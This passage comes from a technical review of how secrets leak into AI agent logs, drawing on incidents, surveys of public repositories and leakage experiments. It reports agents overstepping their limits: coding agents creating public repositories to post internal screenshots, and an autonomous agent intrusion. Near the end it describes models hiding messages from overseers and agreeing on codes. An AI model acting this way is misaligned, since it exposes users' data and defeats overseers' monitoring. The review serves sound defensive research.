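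The accounts also seem to conflict over what kind of data leaked. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the second bulletin, reports that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked, and that its model service does not retain them by default. Yet the attacker took Cursor's agent traces, and such traces consist largely of prompts and outputs. Both accounts can be true, because the traces came from a stored archive and not from live traffic, and a supplier's promise to retain nothing does not protect a copy that the customer keeps elsewhere.

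It can take days to find out what a stolen log contained. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first told the company on 2 November that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. On 4 November, Notion deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks. Fireworks warned on 6 November that customer data might be affected after all, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set of affected data, which included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI assistant from fewer than 1% of workspaces.

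The Notion transcripts contained less than a full agent trace. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, they left out tool call results, and nothing outside the text linked a chat to a person or company. Even so, Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords or API keys they had pasted into a chat. Leaving out tool results removes what an agent reads from files and databases, but not the secrets that users type.

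### The Hermes error dumps

Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, leaked keys in a simpler way. When a request to a model provider fails, Hermes saves the whole request to a dump file for debugging. The request includes an authorization header, which carries the user's API key. According to an October 2026 notice on the project's issue tracker, the dumps kept this header in clear text. Hermes also included the dumps in profile exports, which are packaged copies of a user's setup.

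The export function excluded the obvious places for secrets, including the environment settings file, the ordinary logs and the session transcripts, but it did not exclude the dumps. A user who sent an export to a colleague would have shared a working key without any sign that it was there.

Developers had already raised the problem in *Security Issue*, an earlier entry on the tracker, which recommends leaving the header out of the dumps entirely. The dumps would still show that Hermes had tried to make the request, because they also record its address. The entry also says that the dumps contain the full conversation history and the standing instructions, which are a privacy risk even without a key.

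In *fix*, the contributor officialasishkumar proposed a code change that would also drop the header, but referred to "partially masked" keys, which doesn't match the October notice. Hermes may have masked only some keys, or its code may have changed between the two reports. By mid-November the developers had made Hermes mask the header before it saves a dump. This doesn't change dumps already on a user's disk, so users still have to replace the keys in those.

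The API key in a Hermes dump doesn't have to pass through the model, because ordinary code attaches it to the request and writes the request to disk. Unlike most leaks into agent traces, this is the ordinary weakness in MITRE's catalogue, and a programmer can fix it by changing the function that writes the dump.

### Earlier cases, 2018 to 2025

Websites normally store a password only as a hash, a scrambled value from which it is hard to recover the original. In May 2018 Twitter announced that a bug had written passwords to an internal log before hashing was complete. The company found no sign of misuse but advised all its roughly 330 million users to consider changing their passwords.

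Facebook had the same problem on a larger scale. In March 2019 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the company's internal applications had logged the passwords of 200 million to 600 million users in plain text, in some cases since 2012. More than 20,000 employees could search these records. About 2,000 engineers and developers had run some nine million queries on data that included passwords, though they were not necessarily looking for the passwords. Facebook said it had found no evidence of abuse.

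In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €91 million over the passwords. It found that Meta had not protected them properly and had neither reported the breach to the regulator nor documented it. The fine shows that storing secrets in a log can break the law even if no outsider reads them.

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' chats, API keys and details of the company's internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz's chief technology officer thought others had probably found it too, because it was so easy to find.

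In March 2025, attackers used logs to extract secrets. Projects on the code-sharing site GitHub run automated jobs to build and test their code, and these jobs often need credentials. The attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that more than 23,000 projects used in such jobs. The altered version searched the build machine's memory for secrets and printed them to the job's log. Anyone can read the logs of a public project, so the attackers did not have to send the secrets anywhere.

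GitHub hides known secrets in build logs by replacing them with asterisks. In one incident, attackers encoded the secrets twice in base64, so the filter did not recognise them, but anyone reading the logs could decode them in seconds. The security firm Endor Labs found that 218 projects had printed secrets, most of them tokens that expire when the job ends.

The tj-actions attack comes closer to hidden communication than the other cases, because the attackers deliberately sent data through a log and encoded it to get past a filter. It wasn't steganography, though, because the long encoded strings were plainly visible and people who looked at the logs could see that something was wrong.

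### Comparing the cases

| Case | How secrets got into the log | Who could read them | How long they were there | What a reader could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2018 | A bug logged passwords before hashing | Some employees | Unknown | Log in as a user; no known misuse |
| Facebook, 2019 | Internal applications logged passwords | More than 20,000 employees | Up to seven years | Log in as a user; no known misuse |
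| DeepSeek, 2025 | Software logged chats and keys | Anyone on the internet | Up to about three weeks | Read chats and use the keys |
| tj-actions, 2025 | Attackers' code printed them | Anyone, in public projects | Until the project deleted the log | Use any secret that had not expired |
| Cursor, 2026 | Unknown; they were in agent traces | Cursor, Fireworks and whoever held the key | Probably nine months or more | Enter internal tools and, from there, spread malware |
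| Hermes, 2026 | The error handler saved whole requests | The user and anyone who received an export | Until the user deleted the dump | Run models at the user's expense; no known theft |

The number of secrets in a log is a poor predictor of the damage. Facebook logged hundreds of millions of passwords without any known abuse, while a few credentials in Cursor's traces were enough to get into its internal tools. Facebook's logs were read by employees who had other reasons to use the data and whose queries the company recorded, but Cursor's traces were read by a thief looking for credentials. The lack of known abuse at Facebook is fairly weak reassurance, because someone who logs in with a stolen password looks much like the account's owner, and misuse by an employee could easily go unnoticed.

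A secret in a log is dangerous for as long as it works. Most of the tj-actions tokens expired within minutes or hours, which probably protected many projects, but a company cannot always rely on expiry. *An Exposed Log File, Live Admin Sessions and 50,000 Records* (CryptoCat, 2026) describes a public application log that contained staff members' session tokens, the values that keep a user logged in. The site's own session check rejected the tokens when CryptoCat submitted them, but the service that supplied the data still accepted them.

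Cursor kept its traces for training and analysis, not as audit evidence, but a company that keeps traces for auditors faces the same danger. The danger may last for years if the company follows AWS's guidance on compliance logs.

The Cursor report is valuable mainly because it follows the damage from the supplier's key to the traces, then to the internal tools, the extension cache and users' computers. Few experiments could reproduce that whole sequence. But Cursor has an interest in where the blame falls. Its account opens with "It started at Fireworks", although Cursor had stored the traces, left credentials in them and issued the key. Cursor does acknowledge its part elsewhere in the same post.

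These cases cannot show how often agent logs leak. A leak becomes public only if someone notices it, investigates and publishes the result, and a company that never searches its traces for credentials has nothing to report. The cases are also not fully independent, since Cursor and Notion both traced their losses to Fireworks. Estimating frequency requires counts across many projects, including those without leaks.

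None of the reports contains evidence that a model chose to leak a secret. Twitter and Facebook logged passwords before language models were used as agents. Conventional software wrote the DeepSeek logs and the Hermes dumps, and people planted the tj-actions code. Cursor's case is less certain, because nobody outside the company knows how the credentials got into the traces. An agent may have typed one into a command to do its job, as the agent in the sales report example did with the password plum-Harbor-42. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that an agent meant to leak one.

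Agents can also take secrets on purpose. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes a July 2026 intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The system gained access to internal datasets and to several credentials that the company used for its services. Such an intrusion is a different problem from an agent leaking secrets through the log of its own work.

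## Surveys of deployed tools and public repositories

In 2026, several groups searched large numbers of agent add-ons, settings files, screenshots and transcripts for leaks. Nearly all of this material is public, because outsiders cannot search a company's private logs.

### Skills that print credentials

A skill is a package that equips an agent for a particular task, such as collecting data from a website. It usually combines written instructions for the model with scripts for the agent to run. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied SkillsMP, a public marketplace with 170,226 current and past skills in February 2026. They randomly sampled 17,022 of these skills (10%) and narrowed the sample down in three stages.

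They first searched the skills' instructions and code for credential-related terms and key formats. They kept a skill if its code passed a credential to a risky operation, such as a print command or a network request, or if its instructions contained suspicious wording about credentials. This left 3,156 skills.

They then ran each of these skills in an isolated test environment, using Claude Code and fake credentials with a unique marker for each skill. Every skill got three runs with an ordinary request and three in which the content it processed, such as a web page, contained a planted instruction to reveal the key. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attack run.

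Finally, three of the researchers compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills, because sending a key to the service it belongs to is often necessary. The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues. Careless developers wrote 437 of these skills, which accounted for 1,371 of the issues, and the other 83 were malicious.

Of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, 1,007 (73.5%) involved printed output. Typically, a developer adds a line that prints a login token to check that the login works, then forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the screen of whoever ran it. When an agent runs the script, its software captures everything printed and adds it to the model's input, as it does with any tool result. Anyone who can talk to the agent can then ask for the token, and the model may copy it into a later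 command, file or message. If the software also saves tool results, the token ends up in the trace.

One skill for Google's office software printed two tokens in this way. According to Chen and colleagues, a request as simple as "show me the tokens in the output" could retrieve them. The 73.5% figure is slightly too high for forgotten debugging lines alone, because the category also includes credentials in responses from online services. Another 110 issues involved insecure handling, such as passing credentials as command arguments, as the agent in the sales report example did with plum-Harbor-42.

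Chen and colleagues also found that 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) leaked a credential while running, while the other 54 only had one written into their files. They report the 89.6% as the share of leaked credentials that are immediately exploitable, but it is a share of skills. The test credentials were fake, so the figure does not show how many real accounts an attacker could have entered.

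The paper describes these leaks as happening during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with its classification. In 237 of the 520 skills, the leak appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and the skill qualified only because of the attack runs. The other 283 skills, or 1.7% of the sample, leaked repeatedly without an attack.

The researchers found credentials written directly into 107 skills. Developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after the researchers reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a project. Owners can't delete a key from other people's forks, so they have to revoke it.

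The 3.1% figure could be too low, because the code analysis missed credentials that a script first copied into another variable. It is also a share of skills, so a skill that nobody installs counts as much as one with thousands of users. The figure therefore does not show how often a working agent's log contains a credential.

### Saved approvals in Claude Code

On 1–3 November 2026, the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for a settings file in which Claude Code saves permission rules. Claude Code normally asks before running a shell command. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approved command as a rule in the project folder. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) explains that this rule can be the exact command. If the user in the sales report example had given this answer, the file would contain the full command,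 including plum-Harbor-42.

The file is supposed to stay on the user's computer. When Claude Code creates the file, it tells Git, the software that tracks and shares versions of code, to ignore it on that computer. This setting is not stored in the project, so the protection fails if someone copies the project to another machine. It also fails if Git was already tracking the file, because each new approval is then added to a file the developer is already sharing.

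*SecBlog Weekly 011* (Reed, 2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained 1,379 distinct secrets between them. Apiiro's overall figure of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also covers earlier versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts. Earlier versions added 734 secrets no longer in the current copies, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). That leaves 426 for the shared settings, transcripts and similar files, so the survey is mostly about approvals and only slightly about traces.

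The risk grows as approvals accumulate. KIberblick reports a secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. The exposure also lasted a long time. In repositories with a secret in the current file, the file had first been added a median of 217 days earlier.

Apiiro did not test any of the credentials. It counted a value as a real secret if it either matched a known key format or was a password next to a public address, and if an AI reviewer agreed. One organisation confirmed that its key still worked. Other surveys suggest that the share of working keys varies widely. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites 24,008 secrets found in public configuration files that connect agents to tools, of which only 2,117 (9%) were valid. Reed notes that 81% of the keys that the security company Truffle reported last year still worked six months later.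 Truffle's programme reports keys it has verified, so this figure measures how slowly owners replace working keys, not how many exposed keys work.

Apiiro and Anthropic disagree about how the files became public. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, acknowledged that the software had not removed secrets from saved commands, but thought people had created the exposed copies by hand and committed them (added them to Git's history). Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories with a secret and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. This shows that Claude Code was often involved in saving changes to the file, but not who first added it to the repository, and a developer may have told the agent to commit everything in the folder.

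The same file also appears in packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) explains that publishing a project folder can include the file unless the developer excludes it. *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys*, by the security company Lakera, reports that 428 of about 46,500 monitored packages contained the file. Credentials appeared in 33 of those files, about one in 13. This rate is seven times Apiiro's, but it comes from far fewer files, and the two companies may have counted different things as credentials.

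### Screenshots posted as evidence

Glow, which sells security products, investigated cases in which coding agents published the data themselves. It searched for screenshots that the agents had posted for code reviewers. Glow's *PixelLeak*, released in September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, in more than 900 repositories.

The leaks began when developers asked coding agents to change a program's appearance and attach before-and-after screenshots for a colleague to review. GitHub's image upload works in a web browser, but coding agents usually work from a command line, so some put the images in a public repository and linked to them from the private review. Anyone who found the repository could see the screenshots.

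*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the agent created the public repository in the developer's personal account, which the manufacturer's security team did not monitor. The screenshots showed a utility company's billing records.

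In about a third of the organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. In some large organisations, the agent had found the tool by itself. At one software company, the workaround spread between agents. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved it as a skill for every development task, and they uploaded over 1,000 screenshots and recordings, some showing features still months from release.

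Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5 on a private test version of Minesweeper. In its reasoning text, the agent noted that images from a private repository would not display for reviewers, so it had created a public one. It did not mention that strangers would also see the images. Glow calls this representative of the reasoning at many of the affected organisations.

These leaks differ somewhat from the usual case of a secret slipping into a log, because the agent meant to publish the images. They still count as unintended here because nothing in Glow's account suggests that the agent meant to inform outsiders. The leaks arose from the kind of evidence that overseers ask agents to provide.

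Apiiro and Glow both benefit if customers worry about agents, so their headline numbers deserve a close look. Apiiro's count of 2,539 secrets sounds more alarming than its finding that 98.9% of the current approval files contained none. Glow's count of 13,000 images has no comparison group, so it shows that the problem reached many organisations, but not what share of agents or companies it affected.

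### Secrets in published transcripts

Large collections of agent transcripts are now public. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, which contains 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories, with prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. The sessions come from coding agents that run on GitHub's own servers. GitHub shows these agents' logs to everyone if the repository is public, so the researchers did not need the developers' permission to collect them.

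Richards and colleagues left names, email addresses and biographies out of the user records to protect privacy. They do not report searching the logs for secrets, even though the logs contain more than ten million shell interactions, any of which could have printed a secret. Each session runs in a fresh environment on GitHub's servers, which probably keeps most of the passwords stored on developers' own computers out of the logs.

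Other transcripts are public because developers saved them with their code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 14,789 chat histories that the export tool SpecStory saved in 1,441 public repositories. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories whose developers agreed to public logging. These collections are useful for research on agents, but anyone can also search them for credentials.

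*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) comes closest to an academic count of secrets in agent traces. It covers 230,935 stored sessions of a cybersecurity agent. Searches for known formats found secrets that included 38 distinct Google API keys, 19 Anthropic keys and 104 session tokens. Typically, a user leaked a credential by pasting a whole settings file into the prompt and telling the agent to continue from a failed run. The agent then used the credential in its next tool call, which put it in a second field of the trace.

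These are counts of distinct values and don't show what share of the sessions contained a secret. Most of the session tokens came from output that users had pasted from Burp, a tool for testing websites, and some may have belonged to test systems. The counts could be quite different for a coding or customer-service agent.

### What a search for secrets can find

| Survey | What was searched | Items with a credential problem | Share |
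|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 skills | 520 | 3.1% |
| Apiiro, local approval files | 104,185 files | 1,122 | 1.1% |
| Apiiro, shared settings files | 76,011 files | 298 | 0.4% |
| Lakera | 428 approval files in npm packages | 33 | 7.7% |

These percentages do not measure the probability that an agent's audit log contains a secret. Public files may contain fewer secrets than private logs, because some developers check their files before publishing them. A company's internal agent is also more likely to handle production passwords and customer records than a hobby project's agent. But people who publish an entire project folder may be less careful than a company with a security team. The surveys cannot show which effect is larger.

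The results also depend on what the scanners recognise. In Apiiro's survey, two widely used scanners both missed 215 of the 1,122 files that contained a secret. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a key that entered an agent's transcript when a debugging command listed the running programs. The key was the default value in a longer command, a form that many scanners do not look for.

Searches can also overcount. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and flagged 25,376 potential security issues. Many were references to agents' standing instructions or phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which are not necessarily leaks. The 572 matches for API key formats, from 101 agents, are more worrying, but a string can have the right format without being a working key. One agent accounted for 8,118 of the potential issues, so the total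 is a poor guide to how a typical agent behaves.

Searching logs for passwords would not find a code hidden in wording, such as the choice between "fails" and "is failing". AgentLogs could help estimate how often ordinary agents use each wording, since nearly all of its sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot. But the estimate would be reliable only if the agents in the collection were not already hiding messages, which a password search cannot establish.

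## Experiments on unintended leakage into logs

In experiments, researchers plant the secrets themselves, so they can measure how often an agent that handles a secret writes it down. Surveys of stored files cannot provide this rate, because nobody knows what most of the agents that wrote the files had seen.

### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Researchers put fictional sensitive values, such as a diagnosis or an account number, where the agent will come across them, and decide which ones the task requires. They then run the agent, record what it reads and writes, and search the record for any of the values the task did not require.

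El Yagoubi and colleagues built AgentLeak, which examines logs most directly. It has 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In one, an agent has to schedule a patient's follow-up appointment and check the insurance with the billing department. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, but the task requires only three. A field counted as required only if two expert raters both thought the task at least probably needed it.

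AgentLeak covers seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and files that the agents create. Let V be the set of sensitive values, A the values that the task requires, and C₁ to C₇ the channels. A leak occurs if

there is a value v in V but not in A, and a channel Cⱼ, such that sim(v, content of Cⱼ) > τ

Here sim measures how closely the content matches the value in meaning, and τ is a threshold that El Yagoubi and colleagues set at 0.72. Their detector looks for exact copies and known formats, then uses a language model to find values the agent has paraphrased.

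The set A can differ between channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues are especially strict about logs and saved files, where they forbid some values that the agent needs elsewhere.

In the sales report example, V contains the password plum-Harbor-42. The agent needs the password to run the job by hand, so A includes it for tool inputs, and the command in step 2 is not a leak in that channel. A does not include the password for the log, so the four exact copies in the trace are a leak. AgentLeak counts this as one leaking run, regardless of how many copies the log contains.

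Taken alone, the agent's summary would pass. A note that the password "joins a fruit to a place for ships and ends in 42" would probably count as a leak, even though a search for plum-Harbor-42 would miss it. A code based on the choice between "fails" and "is failing" would not count, because neither wording resembles the password.

### What AgentLeak found

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested five models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's Mistral Large. In each run, one agent coordinated the task and another carried it out. Of the 4,979 traces, 27.2% had at least one forbidden value in the final answer, 46.7% had one in shared memory and 68.8% had one in messages between the agents. In 41.7% of traces, forbidden values appeared in the messages or memory but not in the final answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers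 would have missed the leak.

Attackers made little difference to how often messages leaked. The rate was 69.3% in the half of the scenarios without attackers, 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attackers, messages leaked in only 28–35% of runs. The paper attributes the gap between this and the overall rate of 68.8% to attacks, but the main scenarios without attackers had a rate of 69.3%, so the smaller test must have differed in some other way.

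The evidence on logs is more limited, with only 100 scenarios per model. Forbidden values appeared in the logs in more than 60% of scenarios for all five models. They consistently appeared more often in logs than in tool inputs, where rates ranged from 62% to 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest gap, with 85% for logs and 74% for tool inputs. With so few scenarios, each of these two figures has a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the true gap could be quite different.

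El Yagoubi and colleagues mainly measured reasoning text in the logs, which explains why logs leaked more than tool inputs. A model may work through sensitive data in its reasoning and then leave some of it out of the tool call. Suppose the agent in the sales report example had considered logging in with plum-Harbor-42 but decided to ask for permission first. The password would then be in its reasoning text but not in any command. The strict rule for logs may also widen the gap, because a value that a tool needs can be acceptable in the tool's input and still count as a leak in the log.

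These rates depend on what the model writes. Even if the model never repeated a password, the trace in the worked example would still contain two copies, because tools returned them.

The detector missed 7.4% of leaks in a test and flagged 4.8% of clean passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leakage rates lower bounds because of the misses, although false alarms raise the rates. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94.

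The strict definition probably affects the rates more than these errors do. A typical scenario has about 26 forbidden fields, and a run counts as leaking if it leaks even one of them. If an agent leaked each field with a probability of 4%, independently of the others, 65% of its runs would count as leaking. A leak in this sense does not mean that an outsider saw the data.

### Private data in reasoning text

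Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier study, *Leaky Thoughts*, that models write private data into their reasoning even when told not to. The team gave models fictional user profiles with 26 fields each and asked for one field in a particular situation, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant table. The models were told to use placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning. Eight reasoning models still wrote at least one real value in 19% to 78% of cases. Six of them used placeholders less than 1% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, which used them most often, did so about 5% of the time.

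The researchers then examined 100 reasoning texts that contained private data. In about three quarters of the leaks, the model simply repeated the data. For example, when asked for the user's age, a model would write down the age before evaluating whether to share it.

When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers with an improper disclosure fell by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning texts containing private data rose by about 12 points. A company that judges privacy by its agent's answers could therefore see an improvement while its logs collect more private data.

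Green and colleagues tested only open models, because many commercial services hide the raw reasoning. Most of their tests also consisted of a single question, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps.

Newer open models still leak protected data in their reasoning. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models the records of three people and told them to disclose only the logged-in user's own data. The user then tried to get another person's data, for example by asking the model to correct a wrong number. Protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

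With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 8B leaked in 42% of its answers, down from 55% without reasoning, but 65% of its replies leaked in either the answer or the reasoning. For Gemma 4 31B, the combined figure was 3%. The users in this experiment were trying to trick the model, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary requests cause a leak.

### The same model in different frameworks

A framework is the software that connects agents to models, tools and one another. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 multi-agent AgentLeak scenarios on one open model, Qwen3-32B.

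The researchers first varied how the agents were arranged, using a single framework, LangGraph. They tested a pair of agents, a coordinator with six workers, groups of four, seven and ten equals, and a seven-agent hierarchy. An unauthorised disclosure occurred in 61% to 63% of scenarios in every arrangement, but the arrangement affected who received the data. Agents added to the original pair received a protected value in 34% to 39% of scenarios with a coordinator and six workers, and in 50% to 52% with a hierarchy. The number of agents mattered less than how they were connected. Without an attacker, the rate was between 44% and 46% for groups of four, seven and ten equals.

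Ogundoyin and Ikram then ran the same scenarios in eight frameworks, with the same model, prompts and tools. They counted how often a protected value appeared, excluding disclosures that the scenario's policy allowed. The rate was 43.38% in AutoGen, between 21% and 26% in LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI, and below 0.7% in Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK. Google's ADK had the lowest rate, 0.29%. These rates appear to be shares of recorded events such as messages and tool calls, so they are not comparable with AgentLeak's shares of whole runs.

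Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. In three more rounds, with more randomness in the model's output, no framework's rate changed by more than 0.41 percentage points. Garbled data doesn't explain it either, because the difference remained when the researchers counted only exact values.

The way frameworks pass information along may be part of the explanation. In the hierarchy, some added agents could receive a value only through an intermediary. When this was true of every added agent, AutoGen's disclosure rate was 2.8%, compared with 34.0% when at least one had direct contact with the agent that held the value. LangGraph's rates were 60.3% and 55.9%, respectively. In AutoGen, a value travels further only if agents repeat it in each message, while LangGraph keeps it in a shared state that later agents can read. This doesn't explain why AutoGen had the highest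 rate overall. The researchers collected the records through their own adapters, and a framework that passes less data to its adapter could look safer than it is.

Leakage appears to depend on the framework as well as the model. Qwen3-32B leaked almost nothing in four frameworks and a great deal in the other four, so a model's leakage rate means little without the framework and task. Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran four models in LangGraph, where GPT-5 mini disclosed values to added agents in 57% to 66% of scenarios and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 9% to 12%. They did not run all four models in all eight frameworks, so the low rates in some frameworks may not hold for other models.

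*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 12 combinations of model and framework on 936 office tasks, such as sending a manager an update about a job candidate. Leakage rates ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK, the framework with the lowest rate in Ogundoyin and Ikram's study. The two studies measured different things, because Guo and colleagues counted disclosures to the wrong recipient and worded their tasks to encourage oversharing. But a company still cannot assume that its logs are clean just because its framework did well in one test.

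### Working out a value that the record omits

A log might give away a secret without stating it, if a reader can piece the secret together from other entries. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested this in 179,098 cases. They used single channels, pairs of channels and the combined views of two agents, none of which disclosed the secret on its own. A language model tried to recover the secret and appeared to succeed 550 times, but the researchers checked these cases by hand and rejected all of them. In 60, the secret was there in plain text, and in most of the others nothing in the record pointed to it.

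The values in these scenarios therefore leaked only through explicit mentions, either copied or paraphrased, and removing every mention would have stopped the leaks. This result may depend on the kind of value, since a randomly generated account number leaves no clues elsewhere in a log, but a person's health or religion might.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, created 1,000 fictional users with 17 attributes each, had an agent carry out tasks for them, and asked language models to guess the attributes from the tool calls alone. The guesses were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 18.0% for models that saw no tool calls. Linking four sessions of the same user raised the figure to 32.8%. The models guessed exact identifiers correctly in only 35 of 16,000 attempts. Removing names and numbers from a log probably protects passwords and account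 numbers better than it protects facts about a user's life.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What counted as a leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | Reasoning text with at least one real value | 19–78% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Run with a forbidden value in the log | Over 60% for every model |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Run with a forbidden value in messages between agents | 68.8% |
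| Ogundoyin and Ikram | Recorded event with a forbidden value | 0.29–43.38% |
| Otroshi Shahreza | Reply with protected data only in the reasoning | 3–49% |
| Guo and colleagues | Task with a disclosure to the wrong recipient | 32.5–94.4% |

The findings conflict most on leakage through tool calls. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, studied an attacker who can only send requests to an agent and cannot see its logs. When the requests asked for private data, some of it leaked through tool calls or their results in 27% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the channel. When the researchers removed that wording, the rate fell to between 0% and 6.7%. They concluded that the attack, not ordinary work, caused the leakage. In AgentLeak, by contrast, private data leaked through tool inputs in at least 62% of scenarios, and attacks had little effect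 on leakage in the channels where the paper reports a comparison.

The number of planted values may account for much of this difference. Huang and colleagues' tool test had five private records and retrieved two at a time, which gave the agent far fewer chances to leak private data than AgentLeak's 26 forbidden fields did.

The study's low figures also give a company little assurance that its logs are safe. An agent with a memory of past tasks revealed every record it had retrieved in 100% of trials, but the attacker had to ask for them. A full log already shows what the agent retrieved, so someone who can read it doesn't have to ask.

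The same model's leakage rate can depend on the experimental set-up. In *Loose Lips* (2026), which studied conversations between two agents, Qwen3 8B had an average leakage rate of about 2%, with or without reasoning. The same model leaked in about half of its answers to Otroshi Shahreza's trick questions.

Detectors also differ between studies. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested theirs on a hand-labelled sample containing 32 leaks. It missed six at AgentLeak's threshold of 0.72 and two at 0.50, the threshold they adopted. The studies also report different rates of paraphrasing. In AgentLeak, 82% of the leaks that the researchers classified paraphrased the value. Huang and colleagues read 200 outputs and found leaks in 100, of which 12 contained no exact match.

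The findings are more consistent about where leaks occur. In both AgentLeak and Ogundoyin and Ikram's framework test, final answers leaked less than internal channels. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) reports that agents overshare most in support tickets, and more in notes and handoffs to colleagues than in a company's main records. When agents write such texts, they often combine everything they have seen into one complete account. The agent's summary in the sales report example is this kind of text, and it contained no secret only because the agent left out how it had run the job.

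### What planted data cannot show

Researchers choose how often their experiments prompt an agent to disclose secrets. Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted the later turns of their agents' conversations, and in some of these one agent asked another to confirm a specific value. Such turns made up 8% of the total but produced 58% of the disclosures, so the agents would have disclosed much less if the script had included fewer of them. Nobody knows how often agents in real companies ask each other such questions.

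The planted values are mostly personal and business data, such as diagnoses, salaries and legal strategies. Few are passwords or API keys, which caused most of the damage in the Cursor breach. Models may handle these credentials more carefully than other data, or less carefully if a command will not run without them. Models may also notice that a value is artificial. El Yagoubi and colleagues planted some unique marker strings and found that agents rarely repeated them. They think models have learned to suppress such obvious markers.

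This kind of experiment estimates how likely an agent is to record a secret it encounters. The share of a company's logs that contain secrets also depends on how often its agents encounter them. If 1% of runs involve a secret and 85% of those runs record it, 0.85% of the logs will contain one. If every run begins with the agent reading a configuration file like the one for the sales report, and the software saves tool results in full, every log will contain one. Companies can measure their own share by replacing the real passwords in a test copy of their system with marked fakes, giving the agent its usual work and searching the logs for the fakes.

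## Experiments on models that hide messages in text

Searching a log for planted values does not reveal messages hidden in its wording. An agent that does not control its own sampler has to plan such wording as it writes. Researchers have tested how well models can hide messages this way when asked or trained to.

Encoding a message, decoding one, and hidden reasoning are separate abilities that are easy to confuse. Hidden reasoning means working through a problem step by step in text that appears to be about something else. An agent that encodes the password plum-Harbor-42 in its summary of the failed sales report only has to copy something it already has. To plan a misuse of the password in notes that seem to discuss a missing table, the agent has to disguise each step and then read it back to work out the next one.

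### The first measurements

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one test, a model had to pass a message to another while an overseer model watched. GPT-4 did this undetected about 26% of the time, a clear improvement on the older models.

The sender and receiver needed the same set of symbols and the same encoding and decoding methods. Motwani and colleagues also tested whether two copies of GPT-4 could settle on a method without communicating. The copies chose the same simple method about 56% of the time, but the same complex one only about 16% of the time. This would be an obstacle in an audit log if the agent and the later reader had never agreed on a code, because both would have to guess it. An overseer could probably guess a simple code too.

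A model can also be good at using codes without being good at hiding them. GPT-4 converted text to Base64 and back correctly 92% of the time, but a Base64 string is easy to notice in a summary.

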